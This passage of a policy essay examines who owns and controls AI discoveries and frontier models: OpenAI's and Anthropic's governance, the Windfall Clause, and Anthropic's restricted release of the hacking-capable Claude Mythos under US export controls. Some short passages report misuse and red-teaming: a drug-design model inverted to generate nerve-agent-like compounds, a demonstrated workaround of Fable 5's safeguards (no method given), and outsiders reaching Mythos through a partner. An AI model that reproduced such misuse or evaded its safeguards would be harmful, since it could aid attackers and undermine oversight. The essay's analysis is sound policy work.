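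Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those conversations. The experimental data was public, so Claude could have found the system independently even if the Copenhagen group found it first. The similarity between the findings does not show that one came from the other. An outside examiner with access to the training records and the agents' logs might be able to settle whether Claude's finding did, but Mestre cannot inspect them himself.

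He may have lost something even if Anthropic is right. Scientists usually give credit to whoever publishes first. An invention must also be new to receive a patent, so Anthropic's announcement could count against a later application from Copenhagen. In the United States, neither side could patent the natural enzyme itself, but a useful tool made from it might be very valuable, as CRISPR was.

Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models, which will not help much unless their terms are better. Since 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed it to train on the conversations of users who leave the training setting on, while its business contracts generally exclude training. A university can therefore protect its researchers by buying them accounts under a business contract, much as drug companies protect their data by contract. The contract would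 make it easier to complain about a breach, but somebody would still have to prove what the model was trained on.

### What to publish, license or withhold

Most proofs and predicted protein shapes are safe to publish. Other people can check them and build on them, and nobody has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to make them useful. But a fast method for finding the prime factors of large numbers would make much of today's encryption useless, so its discoverer should give banks and governments time to change their systems before publishing it.

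A promising drug is different because somebody has to pay for the trials. In most countries, an inventor who publishes a molecule before applying for a patent loses the right to one, although American law allows a year after publication to apply. If an AI company published a million candidate molecules for anyone to use, drug companies might therefore be unwilling to test some of them. Instead, the discoverer can patent a molecule and license it cheaply for poorer countries, as members of patent pools do, or a government can pay for the trials and make the result free to all.

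Companies can also share the research around a drug without giving up the drug. OpenADMET, a project funded partly by the Gates Foundation, publishes data and models for predicting whether a molecule will be toxic and whether the body will absorb it. Drug companies lose little by this, since they all want to avoid failures and can still keep their best candidates private.

Some discoveries are too dangerous to publish. In 2022 researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a model that normally penalized toxic molecules to make it favor them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that the model predicted would be more toxic. The researchers published a warning about the experiment but not the list. No benefit to medicine would have justified publishing the list, and patenting the compounds would have disclosed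 how to make them.

The hardest cases are methods that are useful now and could be dangerous later. Scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect *E. coli* bacteria, some at least as effective as the natural virus, and released the models freely (Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*). Such viruses could treat antibiotic-resistant infections and do not infect people. The developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the original training data. But anyone with the weights can train the models further, so publishing the 16 designs was much safer than publishing the models.

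OpenAI chose structured access for GPT-Rosalind, a biological research model it released in 2026 to approved customers such as Amgen and Moderna. Axios reports that customers must do legitimate research aimed at improving health and keep the model secure. This keeps a dangerous capability away from most people who might misuse it, but favours large, well-equipped organisations over small laboratories in poor countries. More than 100 scientists have proposed controlling the most sensitive biological data instead, which would leave most models and discoveries open. Their approach seems better where the danger comes from a small, identifiable set of data, but it would do little about software flaws found by AI, since the code containing them is often already public.

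## OpenAI and Anthropic: public missions and private shareholders

OpenAI can choose who uses GPT-Rosalind because it owns the model. Like Anthropic, it also says that it exists to benefit humanity. Both companies therefore claim to be something like Claassen's steward, an owner who keeps discretion over its property but must use that discretion for others.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Both are registered in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. To sue, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Each company has therefore given another body the job of holding it to its mission.

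### OpenAI's profit cap

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations, far less than it needed for computing power. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take money from investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

OpenAI capped what each investor could receive. The limit was 100 times the investment for first-round investors, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later ones. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

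The cap was too high for an ordinarily successful company to reach. OpenAI designed it in case AI created more wealth than any company had before, and most of the money would then belong to the nonprofit. But OpenAI could renegotiate the cap with its investors. In 2023 it reportedly agreed to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

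The nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023 because it thought he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that safety concerns were part of the reason for Altman's dismissal. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust instead. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

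Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter compare the episode with a dispute at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought that company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions in market value, and the next year it gave the Israeli firm permanent rights to sell there. Fried and Reiter conclude that in both companies the directors protecting the mission hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they intended.

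Two cases are limited evidence, and Altman's critics could reply that the directors failed because they had too little power rather than too much. Fried still makes a good practical point that a board planning to overrule management needs to know beforehand whether employees and suppliers will keep working with it.

### The 2025 conversion

Investors disliked the cap and the nonprofit's control. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI that could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, where it has its headquarters. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they could have gone to court to stop the restructuring.

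OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025, after 18 months of negotiation (*OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*). The conversion removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27% (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). Employees, former employees and other investors received the remaining 47%, according to The American Bazaar. New share sales dilute these percentages, although the Foundation will receive more shares if the company's value rises far enough.

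Whether the Foundation gained or lost money depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion between them.

| Total the company eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

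The new terms are better for the Foundation if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if AI transforms the economy. The cap was meant for the second case, so by removing it OpenAI gave up the part of its promise that mattered most for sharing the gains of transformative AI.

The Foundation kept the right to appoint every director of the company. The attorneys general also obtained several conditions on safety and control:

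- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions, and can stop the release of a model even if it passes the company's own risk tests.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, and within a year the Foundation had to have at least one other director who was not on the company's board.
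- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes in its governance.

Formally, this committee has a stronger power than any found in an ordinary company. Fried doubts that it will restrain OpenAI much, because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and Altman chose the current board. He also expects OpenAI to go back to the attorneys general if the conditions make its shares hard to sell.

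Musk, by then the owner of a competing AI company, had sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission. A federal jury ruled against him in May 2026. The attorneys general have more power than OpenAI's early donors to hold it to its promises, but they are elected officials in two American states, and people in other countries cannot vote for them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". To protect that purpose, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

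The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The share carries no claim on profits and normally no other vote. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, although the directors it elects could. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday business. They would be concerned with extreme events and could, for instance, make sure that managers test a new model for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market.

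Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and elect their own successors. This protects them from investors, but nobody outside the company chooses them on the public's behalf. They have also been slow to use their main power, which is appointing directors. In October, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. When the board has an even number of directors, the chief executive breaks ties.

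Originally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, according to statements by Anthropic and its lawyers quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, defended the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a promising experiment in company law. Fried likes the shareholders' power to overrule the Trust because trustees who can lose their positions are less likely to provoke a crisis like OpenAI's. However, investors would have most reason to vote against the Trust when safety was most expensive, so it would be weakest then.

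It is hard to tell how large a majority shareholders needed to override the trustees. As of 7 October 2026 Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and loops found no provision for this in the company's charter.

### What Anthropic's share sale changed

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026) to the public at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November 2026. Just before it closed, the founders received extra votes for the first time.

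| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Four directors | Elected by the Trust | Elected by the Trust |
| Two directors | Elected by holders of common shares | Elected by a general vote in which the founders have 50.1% |
| One director | Elected by holders of preferred shares, mainly investors | Elected by the same general vote |
| Power to overrule the Trust | A supermajority of shareholders | Founders and employees together, on one reading of the prospectus |

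A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds the single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion ordinary shares held by the founders. These were worth about $141 billion at the offer price. The founders have a majority of the general vote but only roughly 9% of the economic interest.

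Anthropic also created shares for employees that carry no right to profits and give them votes on only a few matters (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the trustees now answer to the people they are supposed to supervise. Those people may care more about safety than a pension fund would, but many of them are rich mainly because of Anthropic's share price.

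Anthropic describes the founders in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). Their votes protect the company from investors who want quicker profits. The seven have worked together for years, and each has one vote regardless of how many shares they own, so power is less concentrated than in a company with one dominant founder. But their duty is no easier to enforce than before, because the public still cannot sue or vote.

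The founders' special share starts to lapse when no more than two founders or their successors remain. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so that a new majority of shareholders could not replace all the directors at once. The Trust would have much more influence at that point.

### The Windfall Clause

Neither company now limits how much profit its investors may keep. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI developers sign a contract promising to give away part of any extremely large profits. The share would rise with profits, measured against the total output of the world economy, much as income tax rises in bands. Their illustrative rates are:

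- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output
- 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%
- 20% on profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% on profits above 10%.

Suppose that world output is $120 trillion and a company makes a profit of $3 trillion in a year, or 2.5% of it.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| Next $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
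| Last $1,800 billion | 20% | $360 billion |
| **Total: $3,000 billion** | | **$370.8 billion** |

The company would give away about 12% of its profit, while a company earning $200 billion would owe only $0.8 billion. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe uses "windfall" only for profits above 1% of world output, where the 20% rate begins.

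Developers should find the promise easier to accept if they make it early. While nobody knows which of them will earn trillions, each takes on only a small chance of owing a large payment, and may gain goodwill from the public and its own staff. The promise will be harder to enforce once one company is earning trillions, because that company will have the strongest reason to escape the contract and the best lawyers to help it. It could reinvest its earnings so that little profit appeared in its accounts. It could also cut its prices, which would reduce the payment but benefit its customers.

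No leading AI developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's original cap was in one way more generous than the clause, because it reserved everything above the limit for the nonprofit, but OpenAI has abolished it. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares in the company to charity, about $113 billion at the offer price, but they choose the causes, and the pledge does not bind Anthropic or its other shareholders.

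### Steward ownership and purpose trusts

Some older companies have gone further and permanently separated votes from profit. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the two principles of "steward ownership". First, people closely connected with the company and its purpose control it, and they cannot sell their votes or leave them to their children. Second, profits serve the company's purpose, so the company reinvests them, donates them or uses them to pay for capital.

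At Bosch, the German engineering company, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but has given up its votes. A separate trust has almost all the votes but no significant claim on profits, so the trustees cannot enrich themselves by raising the dividend, and the foundation cannot press the managers to raise it. At the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, a foundation controls about three-quarters of the votes with little more than a quarter of the shares, and outside investors trade most of the other shares on the stock market.

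A perpetual purpose trust is similar but serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, an American clothing company, gave all the voting shares to such a trust and the rest to a nonprofit that fights climate change. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* argues that a purpose trust could protect an AI company's mission better than a nonprofit parent does. It also suggests a "golden share", which would let an outside organisation block specific violations of the mission but otherwise leave decisions to managers.

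*Shared Code* acknowledges that purpose trusts usually need a business that already makes money, and that investors remain wary of them. Bosch could fund slow growth from its profits, whereas a new AI developer has to buy enormous amounts of computing power first. Established companies can face resistance from investors too. The online marketplace Etsy gave up its plan to become a public benefit corporation because of pressure from investors.

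Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* favors purpose trusts over the public fund in Sanders's bill. It argues that a government dominated by the very rich might not use its stake to benefit the public, and that several trusts could pursue different visions of what AI is for. Trusts would avoid giving one political party control of the industry, but someone would still have to choose the trustees and decide how to compensate the present owners.

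### Raising capital without selling votes

Anthropic's share sale suggests that investors are less wary of a company's public duties than they were. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* reports that investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that some might discount the shares because of those duties. But these investors were buying a stake in one of the few leading AI developers, so a smaller company with the same structure might find it much harder to raise money.

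But investors can influence a company even without votes. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a private sale to seven technology companies. It has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. The proceeds cover about an eighth of that, and the rest has to come from customers, lenders or more investors.

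Several of the companies Anthropic will pay for computing are also shareholders. Amazon owns about 14.6% and Google about 13.4%. Their shares carry no general vote, but suppliers have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner found no sign that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. But if the board delays a profitable model for safety reasons, Anthropic must still pay for the computers it ordered, and neither the Trust nor the founders' votes can change that obligation.

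OpenAI has the same need for money, and its conversion removed the limit on returns to make investment more attractive. It does not plan to sell shares to the public before 2027, but a listing could create new demands for change.

### Who may rewrite the promise

A company can usually change the restraints it sets on itself. OpenAI raised its cap on investor returns and then removed it. Anthropic's leaders gave themselves a majority of the general vote shortly before outsiders could buy shares. Both companies had reasons, but neither needed the agreement of the people its mission is meant to benefit.

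A promise is harder to change when an outside body must approve the change. A Danish foundation that controls a company cannot alter its charter without the consent of a public authority. OpenAI's talks with the attorneys general had a similar effect in 2025, when the company had to keep its nonprofit in control. Advance notice of later changes gives officials time to go to court, though it is weaker than a right to refuse the changes. Anthropic has no comparable supervisor because it has never been a charity.

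A rule that nobody can change would also be a mistake. The people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 terms did not foresee ChatGPT, and a trust might need new powers to deal with risks its founders did not imagine. Anthropic told investors it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It could keep that flexibility and still give an independent regulator or court the final decision on changes that weaken the Trust, or at least publish the trust agreement in full.

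### The companies' case for growth

OpenAI and Anthropic answer that they cannot deliver the benefits of AI unless they are large and profitable. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that commercial success also pays for the mission directly, because it makes the Foundation's shares more valuable. The Foundation has promised an initial $25 billion to cure diseases and protect society from AI's risks. Anthropic says that being at the frontier and making AI safe reinforce each other, and it has given up some profitable products, such as image and video generators, to save computing power for safety and research.

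The need for money is hard to dispute. OpenAI's early donations would not pay for one leading model today, and a laboratory without models has no benefits to share. Revenue also comes largely from people and businesses that find the systems useful. These are reasons to raise enough money to build and distribute AI, but they don't explain why investors' returns had to become unlimited.

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI also gives it a reason to avoid using its veto. If stopping an unsafe model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a stake worth $130 billion would lose $13 billion, more than half of what the Foundation has promised to spend. Its directors would have to approve that loss for the sake of the mission. Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing in the same position, which is an advantage of keeping profits away from the people responsible for stopping an unsafe model.

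## Claude Mythos: who received access and who decided

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it could have sold to millions of customers. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how an attacker could use them. Anthropic offered it only to organisations that would use it to make software safer, and at first Anthropic chose those organisations itself. By July, according to press reports, Anthropic needed the US government's approval for its list of organisations.

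### The first partners

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April, along with Project Glasswing, the programme for using it in cyber defence. The model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic said the model's hacking ability had come with general improvements in coding and working independently, and that the company had not set out to build a hacking tool.

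The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns* reports that Glasswing began with 12 technology and security firms and later added 40 more organisations, with $100 million in credits for using the model. The partners used the model as a service and did not receive its weights. Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners, as were Amazon and Google, which own large stakes in Anthropic. Much of the world depends on Amazon's and Google's software, so an independent committee would probably have picked them too, but Anthropic also had a financial reason to include them.

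On the day of the announcement, a small group of outsiders gained access to the model through another company that worked with Anthropic, much as Khan had gained access to Urenco's centrifuges through a contractor. The group reportedly did no hacking, and Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its own systems were breached. Because the group did not get the model's weights, Anthropic could still cut off its access, whereas Urenco could not get its designs back from Pakistan.

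### More flaws than people could repair

Within a month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

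Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. Claude rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these by 22 May. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75.

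Anthropic concluded that dealing with software flaws now took longer than finding them. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already exists and write a report, and then the maintainer has to design a patch and persuade users to install it. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-generated reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

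The number of patches was low partly because little time had passed. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainer about 90 days to fix it before publishing it, and most of that period remained. Companies repairing their own code were much faster because they did not have to wait for a volunteer in another organisation. Customers of Claude Security, a separate product that used an ordinary public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

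Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project once they met its security requirements. They included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic picked organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

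Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. But it would not yet release its own model to everyone, because it knew of no developer, including itself, with safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

### The governments and banks left out

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank named at the launch. On 4 May the euro area's finance ministers met to discuss Mythos, which no EU government could use. By then the White House had spent several weeks blocking Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more organisations access, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*.

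Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, made the most specific argument for access. It said European banks could not realistically test their systems against an attacker who had the model unless they could use it too. The European Central Bank began asking lenders how they were preparing. The head of the International Monetary Fund warned that the international monetary system lacked the protections it would need against a sustained attack using AI.

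EU institutions asked for access too. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a public database of software flaws and supports the national teams that respond to attacks, so it would have to help with any wave of attacks caused by such models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, that only a few countries, including Britain, had initially been allowed even to evaluate the model.

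Washington gave two reasons for refusing. The model could write working attacks, so every new user increased the risk of misuse. Washington also thought the secure facilities, access controls and monitoring needed for a larger group did not yet exist. The break-in on launch day gave the second reason some support. However, the US National Security Agency was already using Mythos and the Treasury had asked for it, so allies could reasonably suspect that Washington also wanted to keep an advantage.

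Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, disagreed with the Bundesbank and warned that immediate, broad access could endanger Swiss banks, because a bank that suddenly learned of hundreds of flaws might be unable to deal with them. That is a good reason to admit banks gradually and make sure they have enough staff, but it does not explain why an American bank should go first.

Most countries had no partner organisation even after June, though they benefited when Microsoft or Mozilla fixed a product their citizens used. Nobody in the programme was likely to scan software written for one country's tax office or hospitals, but an attacker with a similar model could. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Anthropic let partners share their findings with regulators and open-source maintainers. Sharing findings helps a regulator whose banks use the same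 products as a partner, but not one worried about a system that no partner has examined.

### The export-control order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public within ten days of writing that no developer had strong enough safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic removed some of them for Mythos 5, which it offered to far fewer customers. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic itself judged them good enough.

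At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export law can apply within the country because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export".

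The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* explains that to keep them on for Americans only, Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality. Many people also used the models through other companies' software and had no account with Anthropic. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

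The government's letter did not say what the danger was. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other companies' public models could also find. Anthropic thought that by this standard no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

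Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's insistence on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance when the Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the models. Other observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by publicizing how dangerous its model was.

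The order is hard to judge because the government did not publish its evidence. If Anthropic described the demonstration correctly, switching off both models was out of proportion to the danger. The choice of whom to exclude is also hard to defend on security grounds, because the order applied to a British hospital engineer but not to an American criminal.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", which were American organisations, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Four days later the department withdrew the order, and Anthropic could export both Fable and Mythos without a licence. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of these and future models, according to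 the Commerce Secretary's letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### Government approval and the British testers

The government kept much of its influence after the export controls ended. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the organisations they admitted to their restricted security programmes. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. OpenAI had already delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman said he did not mind extensive safety tests but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

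A company that has just had its main products switched off for 18 days is likely to feel pressure to comply with an official request, so the government could get its way without a formal veto.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and offered it only to organisations in the United States. The UK AI Security Institute did not receive it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

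Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). De Zoete's account of GPT-6 Astra fits that policy only if American agencies had tested the model first.

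An American review of a few days would do Britain little harm, but a long one would matter more. The institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, and its findings are most useful while the developer can still change or delay the model. Excluding the institute could also harm Americans, because it had helped to test the safeguards on Fable 5.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped its request. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The reversal allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to share models with the institute but did not require them to, since the institute tests models by voluntary agreement. Anthropic had said in September that it was working with the US government to offer Mythos 5.1 to more partners at home and abroad (Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*).

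### The backlog in November

Meanwhile, Anthropic kept using Claude to find flaws in open-source software. Its new public dashboard showed the number of reports and patches as of 22 May, and Coopersmith (2026) quoted the figures the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
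|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But over those five months Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the backlog tripled. Some of the backlog may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check. Maintainers sometimes ask for unchecked reports because they arrive sooner.

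Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found far fewer repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed in November, 15 more than in September. Over the same two months, the number of duplicates rose from two to well over 1,600. Some duplicates are to be expected if findings wait so long that someone else reports them first.

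The figure of 217 is probably too low, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, and Garrity had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to the company. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figure of 629. For each finding Anthropic has not yet published, the ledger shows a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. Until then, readers have to trust the company's account of what it found. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had already complained about this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, his response to the May figures. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

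Claude also seems to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By early November, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports. He judged that 19 were not security flaws and that the other six were low severity.

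Anthropic says reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. It is evidence that Claude usually finds real bugs, but much weaker evidence that those bugs are new or worth a volunteer's time.

Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws that Garrity traced. He takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the programme. These counts exclude the repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own products, so the programme has done more good than the open-source figures show.

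In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes the company as still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The scanner avoids that bottleneck by shifting validation to the maintainers, who were already short of time.

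### Who held which rights

| Party | What it had | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Title to the model, its income and the first choice of users | Government orders and requests |
| US government | Power to stop the model from reaching particular users | No clear power to make Anthropic admit anyone |
| Glasswing partners | Permission to use the model | Anthropic or the government could end it |
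| Open-source maintainers | Reports of flaws, and the decision what to fix | Their own time |
| Everyone else | Safer software, once they installed the patches | No access and no say |

Anthropic still owned Mythos, but from June it could not be sure it could sell it. The US government held an important part of the right to manage the model without buying a share in the company. The governments behind Urenco also control a technology through a veto, but each needs the others' consent, whereas the US government could act alone, even when it excluded allies.

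A European bank that wanted Mythos therefore needed approval from both Anthropic and the US government, and had no vote in either decision. The partners that received access were authorised users in Schlager and Ostrom's sense, meaning they could use the model but had no say over the rules. In June, partners outside the United States suddenly lost their permission.

In Claassen's terms, Anthropic behaved partly like a steward, because it gave up sales to protect people who were not its customers. It also gained publicity and better relations with some of the world's largest companies. Nobody outside the company could have enforced a duty to share the model more fairly.

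### Whether a company should choose

There is a case against letting Anthropic choose even if it chose well. Whoever controls a model like Mythos decides who can prepare for attacks first, and that decision affects people all over the world who did not elect Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor the government is known to have given rejected organisations a way to appeal.

People disagree about who the defenders are, so a rule such as "defenders first" would not determine who should get access. An American company may think first of the firms whose software its customers use, and a small country of its national cybersecurity agency. That agency might belong to a government that also spies on its opponents, and a company has no accepted way of deciding whether such a government should be able to protect itself.

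In Anthropic's defence, giving access to a short list of companies with widely used software and large security teams was the safest option feasible in April. A general release would have given attackers the model before anyone had used it to fix software flaws. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, those flaws would have remained while competitors built models that could find them. No international body was ready to pick the recipients, and governments have argued for years over a similar question, who should get vaccines in a pandemic.

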